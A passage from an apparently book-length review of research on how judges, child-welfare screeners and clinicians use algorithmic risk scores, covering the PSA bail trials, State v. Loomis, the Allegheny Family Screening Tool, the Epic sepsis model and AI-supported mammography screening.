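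*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial. Among defendants who, like the young shoplifter, scored 5 for a new arrest, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when commissioners had the printout. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

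However, Greiner and colleagues found in the first year's data that bail types and amounts varied much less when commissioners had the printout. Treating similar defendants alike has some value even if it doesn't change how they behave afterwards.

### Errors that nobody can observe

Rearrest rates capture only one kind of mistake, which is releasing someone who then commits a crime. They miss cases where a commissioner demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, because nobody sees what that person would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affected how the PSA was built. APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, from the initiative that supports the tool, explains that the PSA's makers could use only half of 1.5 million records, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

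Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem with an argument that doesn't require guessing about any individual. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly divided into two equal groups (the numbers here are invented). Without the score, commissioners give signature bonds to 550 people who behave well and 150 who do not. With the score, they give them to 570 who behave well and 130 who do not. Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people, N, who would behave well on a signature bond. The commissioners therefore demanded cash unnecessarily from N − 550 people in the first group and N − 570 in the second. N is unknown, but it cancels out when one count is subtracted from the other, so there were 20 fewer unnecessary demands with the score. There were also 20 fewer mistaken releases, so the score prevented 40 errors in total.

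In the real data, neither kind of error changed significantly.

The argument depends on the printout affecting defendants only through the commissioner's decision. That is a little doubtful in Dane County, since the lawyers on both sides could also see it and may have discussed it in front of the defendant. Wang and Baiocchi's point about trials that give each person advice on only some cases also applies here, because the same commissioners decided cases with and without the PSA. If they learned from the printouts what to look for, their decisions would have improved in both groups, and the trial would not have detected the improvement.

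Commissioners made the final decision in every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range of possible results for the PSA alone. They still found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. Some of the excess came from the county's table rather than the scores. The table recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than commissioners thought necessary, and the county could have revised it without changing the scoring formula.

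### When bail changes nothing

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons for the null result. The first is that the PSA sorted defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The second is that the type of bail had little effect on defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, in which case even a perfect forecast could have prevented little misconduct.

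In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general criticism of risk scores. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know how bail would change that. Two defendants can have the same high score even though bail would keep one out of trouble and the other would reoffend either way.

The same researchers ran a trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. Across 9,855 cases, judges released about 18% of defendants without bail when they had no PSA and 24% when they had one, a much larger change than in Dane County. Perhaps judges rely more on the printout when the file contains little else. The recommendations also pushed judges mostly towards release, because they favoured it in about two-thirds of cases and Utah's judges were much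 stricter than that.

Calculated from the published tables, the rate of rearrest within two years was roughly 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues show that whether Utah's judges decided better with the score depends on how much weight one gives to the harm of imposing bail relative to the harm of a new crime. Someone who thinks bail does serious harm should prefer the decisions made with the PSA.

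### Kentucky, Texas and Virginia

Trials of risk scores last a few years at most, but courts use the scores for longer. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. According to *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), the law also made release without money bail the default, which judges could override. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the increase eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

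Travis County, Texas, had a similar experience over a shorter period. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that when the county abruptly introduced risk assessment, release without money bail rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

Virginia gave judges a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also used the scores less over time, whereas people who worry about automation bias usually assume that users rely on a tool more as they get used to it.

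*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a more favourable pooled analysis of 22 studies, which found less incarceration and slightly less reoffending where courts used risk assessment. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trials and the better natural experiments deserve more weight.

A recommendation can influence a judge separately from the risk score. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores before June 2011, when they began to get explicit recommendations for defendants below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses that change to isolate the effect of the advice. For cases near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime,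 the judge can point out that the state's own tool recommended release. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because blame shifts from the person to the tool.

### Whom judges override

Judges who override a score may have information that the formula leaves out, such as how serious the alleged violence was. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether judges use such information well. In the American city it covered, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

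According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were stricter with defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address was a poor predictor of how they would behave. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. A court could still use the method to find out which judges' overrides help, which it can't learn by counting overrides.

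Judges in Virginia departed from the recommendations by treating young defendants leniently, even though young people reoffend more, and by giving Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people are less to blame, so a judge who gives less weight to a 19-year-old's risk score may be applying the law's values. That reasoning does not justify the racial gap, although unrecorded differences between cases may explain part of it.

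Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Stevenson had found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. The findings are compatible because Albright looked at the type of bail and Stevenson looked at whether people stayed in jail.

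Public pressure does not seem to make judges use algorithmic advice better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed.

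### Why the predicted gains did not appear

Much of the optimism about bail algorithms comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases. They estimated that it could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

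They too had to deal with unseen outcomes, so they relied on cases reaching lenient and strict judges more or less at random. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge, and it generally did. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk, and judges in general gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people arrested for something minor.

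In the simulation, an algorithm replaced the judge, whereas in real courts algorithms only advised judges. The simulation also dealt with detention, which rules out missed hearings and new crimes outside jail. Dane County's commissioners were instead choosing between two routes to release, because a defendant who pays cash bail also goes home.

The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg's model was trained on local data, while the PSA applies the same points everywhere. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of how well they rank people by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Better software might help, but studies of crime prediction have had mixed results on whether machine learning beats the older formulas, so the difference in algorithms is probably a minor part of the explanation.

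Judges have aims other than prediction. Stevenson and Doleac argue that studies may have counted deliberate leniency towards young defendants as forecasting error, which would exaggerate how much an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions. New York's bail law reduces this problem because it requires judges to consider only the risk of flight. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. But it was unclear whether the algorithm should replace judges in every decision, because that depended on how one values the different errors.

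The main explanation varies by place. If only 5% of defendants in Dane County respond to bail, following the PSA in every case would have achieved almost nothing. In Virginia, judges' discretion did more to limit the effect, and some of that discretion was legitimate.

### State v. Loomis and the secret formula

A defendant can at least check his PSA scores. If the shoplifter's missed court date was a clerical error, his lawyer can see it on the printout and work out that the correct scores are 3 and 4. COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to courts and prisons, uses a secret formula. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it think it is close to a simple sum of weighted factors.

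Eric Loomis challenged that secrecy in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

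Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not test whether the score was accurate because the company would not disclose how it weighted the factors. The score described groups of similar offenders, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. And the tool took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, that the judge had other information about him, and that using sex made the tool more accurate. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

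The Wisconsin court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest they rate minority offenders too high, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

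The warning is useful, but it is the same for every defendant, so it can make a judge trust COMPAS less in general without helping her decide whether a particular score is wrong. In the algebra of the first section, a judge who becomes more sceptical will correct more errors (d rises) but also reject more correct scores (f rises). Her decisions improve overall only if she has other evidence to distinguish wrong scores from correct ones, and the evidence she would need includes the secret weights.

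Laboratory evidence on the effect of such general descriptions is mixed. In the aircraft experiments, a description of how well the adviser had been tested influenced West Point cadets but had almost no effect on the public. Judges are professionals too and may respond like the cadets, but they read the same warning in file after file, which may weaken its effect.

The duty to give independent reasons is stronger because an appeal court can check whether the reasons exist, though not whether they would have led to the same sentence without the score. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score may sincerely find the other facts more alarming and then write reasons that never mention COMPAS. European courts have been more willing to treat a score as a decision in itself when others rely heavily on it.

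### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have mostly concerned local practice. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) tested the tool on the county's defendants. It advised the county to limit its use of the missed-court score in decisions about services, clarify its override procedures, and monitor how overrides affect decisions. Monitoring would provide evidence about the effect of overrides, which the Loomis warning cannot provide.

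In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed rule of evidence that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. The rule would do little to help a defendant like Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail or sentencing hearings, and state courts have their own rules.

Dane County announced, without waiting for its trial's results, that from January 2020 it would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The trial's final report, which found no effect, came four years later. In 2026 the county began a new project to plan its pretrial system, covering each decision from the first contact with police to the end of the case (WisPolitics, *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*).

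## Risk scores for child-abuse hotline calls

American child-protection agencies receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. A visit can distress a family unnecessarily, but children may be left in danger if nobody visits. Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate, which is too little time to read years of records on the family properly. A risk score condenses those records into one number, but staff also have the caller's account of what is happening now.

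### One call in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. County staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the screening procedure.

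Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. State staff classify the report as neglect. For neglect reports, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. If the teacher had alleged abuse as state law defines it, the county would have to investigate regardless of the risk score.

The screener reads the report and looks up the household in the county's data warehouse, which holds records such as earlier reports, foster placements and adults' arrests. Then she runs the tool, which uses records like these, but not race, to estimate how likely each child in the home is to end up in court-ordered care within two years if the county investigates. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows only the highest. If a boy scores 14 and his baby sister 16, the screener sees 16, but she still decides whether the county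 investigates.

If the baby scores 18, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. This happens when the top score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. The county then investigates by default, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. Another protocol recommends against investigating when the scores are low and the children are older, but the screener can override it without approval.

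The investigators who visit the home never see the score, so it can't influence their findings. Screeners almost never find out what happened to the family, which gives them little chance to learn which scores to distrust.

### When the tool showed wrong scores

During the tool's first years, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros for families that did have records, so the calculation left out parts of their history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether screeners notice when a score is wrong, an experiment that nobody could ethically run on purpose.

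De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the fault's effects by comparing the scores that screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with scores recalculated afterwards. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Some differences had causes other than the fault, such as a later change in which adult was listed as the perpetrator in the case file. The researchers do not say who discovered the fault.

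At that time the tool labelled a case "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal. Screeners and their supervisors could override the label. They did so in 34% of all labelled cases and 43% of the wrongly labelled ones, so they caught some of the errors, but the county still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases.

Screeners were better at noticing when the score understated the danger. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who had not seen the scores, largely agreed with the screeners. They opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

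The screeners could do this because they still had the caller's account and the original records, where the missing history was easy to see. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the score came without an explanation. A list of its inputs might have let screeners see the zeros, or led them to stop reading the original records.

Screeners took some account of the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterward, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The rate was about as high for cases that deserved the label but for which the tool displayed a much lower score. If the label alone had caused the rise, the rate for those cases should have stayed nearer 58%. Perhaps having the tool made screeners read family histories more carefully, or perhaps there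 were too few cases with badly understated scores to show a difference.

### Racial gaps in the scores and in the decisions

More than half of the neglect reports that screeners send for investigation in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only about 13% of residents are Black. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked in 2022 what would have happened if the county had simply obeyed the score. After their paper appeared, the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

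| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The simulated rule investigates every child whom the tool rates high risk, which is 58% of all the children, so part of its wider racial gap comes from investigating more families of both races. But the gap is also wider in relative terms. The rule would have investigated Black children 36% more often than white children, compared with 16% more often for the screeners.

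The corrected data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because their interviews showed that screeners disagreed with the outcome the tool predicts and with how its accuracy is measured. The tool predicts removal from the home, but screeners have to decide whether a family needs a visit now.

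Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, using almost 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Beforehand, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards, and by 6 points among the highest-scoring reports, most of which the county now investigates by default. This suggests that the default limited the influence of individual screeners' biases.

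However, two of the three authors built the tool and have a financial interest in a company that does such work. The overall gap also widened again in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. De-Arteaga and colleagues, and the first two rows of the table, show little change over a shorter period.

The two comparisons are compatible. Screeners using the tool produced a narrower gap than the tool would have alone, and probably a somewhat narrower one than they had without it. But Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the county was still 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. They judge that potential by whether children left at home entered foster care within six months.

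### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies measured whether children came to less harm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured this in a large Colorado county, in a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to discuss new reports, and they sent investigators to about 30% of the families. The teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal, but only for randomly chosen households.

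The score was based mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not take the current allegation into account. The tool scored 0.76 on a ranking measure on which pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73. No score triggered a default decision. Workers could choose whether to consult the tool, and they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.068; chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components before the trial but not how to combine them. Hospital-confirmed maltreatment was too rare for the trial to detect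 a change.

Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but the total number of investigations did not rise, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. The children whom teams with the score decided not to visit also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

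The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the score available, workers more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Each kind of mention rose by about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefit appeared almost entirely in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

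Looking for a score may have reminded workers to think about the past, but that reminder alone was probably not enough to help the children. For 11% of the children in the score group, workers tried to look at the score while the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the children without scores.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and also found that the workers rarely changed a decision to match a score. They noticed very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm lacked context and gave too much weight to history and to particular risk factors. Wildeman expects such tools to have a modest effect. The Colorado results suggest that a score can still help workers who don't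 follow it, a benefit that researchers would miss if they measured only how often decisions matched scores.

Grimon and Mills also claim complementarity, but their trial directly compared only workers who had the score with workers who didn't. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires investigation of some allegations whatever the score, so they estimated the results of such a group. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the estimated harm to children was statistically indistinguishable from the harm when teams had the score.

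### What families can see and contest

County records hold more information about families who use public services than about families who pay for help privately, and the Allegheny tool learns from those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among cases that deserved the mandatory label, screeners investigated families from poor and better-off neighbourhoods at similar rates. That is reassuring about the screeners, but it doesn't show whether the tool gives poor families high scores too easily. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that the tool has also made screeners' work more complex, because they now have to correct its biases too.

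The county replies that screening calls without the tool would be worse. NCJA reports that its director of human services, Erin Dalton, argues that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* cites an independent ethics review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The county also considered a 2022 Associated Press article about racial disparities inaccurate in several places and published a rebuttal.

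A tool that is more accurate overall can still give a family the wrong score. In Allegheny County, a parent has no practical way to find such a mistake because nobody outside the screening process sees the score. During the fault, a false alert could have led to an investigation without the family ever learning that the score had contributed. When Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a similar tool, it planned to share scores. One of its managers called it "unethical not to share the score with families", according to Medical Xpress (2022).

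The Associated Press reported concerns that the tool could discriminate against disabled families, according to WESA's *Sally Ho* page. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article from a campaigning group, says a federal inquiry into these concerns began in 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme to help agencies pilot predictive tools, including for hotline calls.

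The county's website still describes the tool as in use, though the faulty version is gone. Oregon stopped using its own tool after concerns about how it affected Black families, and Illinois also dropped one, according to the Pulitzer Center.

### What made correction possible

The Allegheny fault was unusually easy to catch because screeners could still see in the records the facts that the tool had lost. A score can also be wrong when every input is correct, if the family is unlike those in the training data, and then there is no missing record to reveal the error. This difference may partly explain why screeners coped fairly well while most judges in the earlier study did worse when they overrode the algorithm.

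Screeners also had real authority to disagree with the tool. Overriding an alert required a supervisor's approval, which supervisors gave in about a third of cases. By contrast, some of the Polish managers discouraged advisers from changing a jobseeker's category. The screeners' overrides corrected individual cases but did not fix the underlying fault. Measuring that fault required recording what the tool had displayed and recalculating what it should have displayed. An agency that keeps no such record could have the same problem for years without detecting it.

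The two counties' results can't simply be combined. The narrowing of racial gaps in Allegheny seems to depend on a default that Colorado's teams did not have, and the reduction in injuries in Colorado came from group discussions, in a trial where only about 4% of the children were Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume they will get the same results. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* explains that New York City's agency uses a score to select cases for staff review. If caseworkers there don't know the score exists, as PMC Intelligence Desk claims, they can't correct it.

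Even in Allegheny, the 2017 findings may no longer hold. The screeners who resisted the wrong scores had all learned to read the records without a score. Child-protection agencies have high staff turnover, so after ten years many screeners may never have worked without one. The county could test whether current screeners catch errors as well as the earlier ones did by giving them old cases in training, some with deliberately wrong scores.

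## Hospital alarms and AI reading of medical images

When people receive an algorithm's output, and what they are doing at the time, can matter as much as its accuracy. A child-protection screener sees a risk score while she has the family's file open and is deciding what to do. A hospital alarm interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with someone else, so it has to be right often enough, and early enough, to justify the interruption. Software that reads medical images doesn't interrupt in the same way, because the radiologist was going to look at the scan anyway.

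### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to hundreds of American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a score estimating their risk of sepsis. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when it passes a threshold.

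In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

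Part of the problem is that sepsis is uncommon. The model wrongly flagged only 17% of the patients without sepsis, but they outnumbered patients with it by 14 to 1, so there were seven false alarms for every true one.

Many of the true alarms were also unnecessary, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whom doctors had been slow to treat. If each assessment took ten minutes (an invented figure), finding that one patient would take more than six hours.

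Staff who get mostly false alarms tend to stop checking them carefully, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue. Suppose nurses start dismissing half of the alerts unread, roughly at random. 88% of the dismissed alerts will be false, so the nurses will seldom learn from experience to stop. But the share of sepsis cases that staff notice because of the alarm will fall from 33% to about 17%. Calling this algorithm aversion would be a little unfair, because the nurses' time might do more good with other patients.

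Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had set the threshold too low, which would be expected to produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation. The company also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss some of the 843 cases the model caught at the lower one.

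### Alarms that arrive after the doctor

Epic had reported accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83 on the ranking measure used earlier for the pretrial tools, but the Michigan team got 0.63. Much of the difference probably comes from timing. According to Singh, Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

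Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The original model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so the order may raise the score and set off an alarm at a quarter past two. A careless test would count this correct alarm as a success, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

When a later analysis used only data from before patients received tests or treatment for sepsis, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

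### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. To make the comparison fair, they set each model's threshold at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

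| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking measure | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The ranges show the worst and best results among the four sites. The new version performed better at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. When it caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the staff, depending on the site.

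False alarms remain a problem. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. If staff use the score to predict sepsis at any point during the stay, the number falls to 4 to 8. Wong and colleagues suggest that this is accurate enough to add a patient to a watchlist, which staff can review together at a convenient time. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more likely to be right.

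The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Timing is also still a problem, because the new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the evaluation.

The test is also partly circular. Its definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create a case that counts as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not rise at any of the sites after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. Nobody measured whether the new alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

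### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could select the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports.

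In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. According to the summary in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the radiologists had 44% less reading to do, with no significant rise in false positives. A conventional programme reads each scan twice, so 1,000 women need 2,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves 1,120, enough to read every scan once and about 120 of them a second time.

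A higher detection rate is not always good, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings in women who had received the all-clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 73.8% of cancers in the conventional group and about 80.5% in the AI group, a statistically significant gain. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear.

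### Why sorting works better than interrupting

MASAI's software succeeded even though its warnings were probably less reliable than Epic's. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested MASAI's version of the software on past examinations, and 87% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, about 5.6 of the 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women were among the 120 or so scans that went to two readers. That is one cancer in about 21 flagged scans, compared with one sepsis case in eight patients flagged by the original Epic model.

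False alarms from the sepsis model create extra work, because someone has to stop what they are doing and go to the bedside. When the mammography software gives a healthy woman a score of 10, a second radiologist reads her scan, but that would have happened without AI too. Flagged scans therefore add no work, and unflagged ones save a great deal of it.

The risk in this arrangement is that radiologists become careless with low-scored scans. On the same assumptions, a radiologist would read about 1,000 of these scans for each cancer among them, and with a reassuring score beside every one, it would be easy to stop looking closely. No second reader would catch a missed cancer, because one person would sign off a result that used to need two. Interval cancers are the best available check on this risk, and they did not increase.

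Better software may not remove the risk. The newer version in the same study gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1% with the older version. But the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%, so more than half would still have gone to a single reader.

MASAI also combined two uses of AI, sorting the radiologists' work and showing them the software's marks on scans. Reading fewer scans twice can't by itself explain why the radiologists found more cancers. The marks may have helped, or the radiologists may have looked harder at scans they knew had high scores, but the trial can't separate these explanations.

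In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The method saves no reading time, since both radiologists still read every scan, but the AI's mistakes can't influence their initial readings.

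### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how far such mistakes spread. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion and showed them suggestions, which they said came from an AI system but had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

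| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

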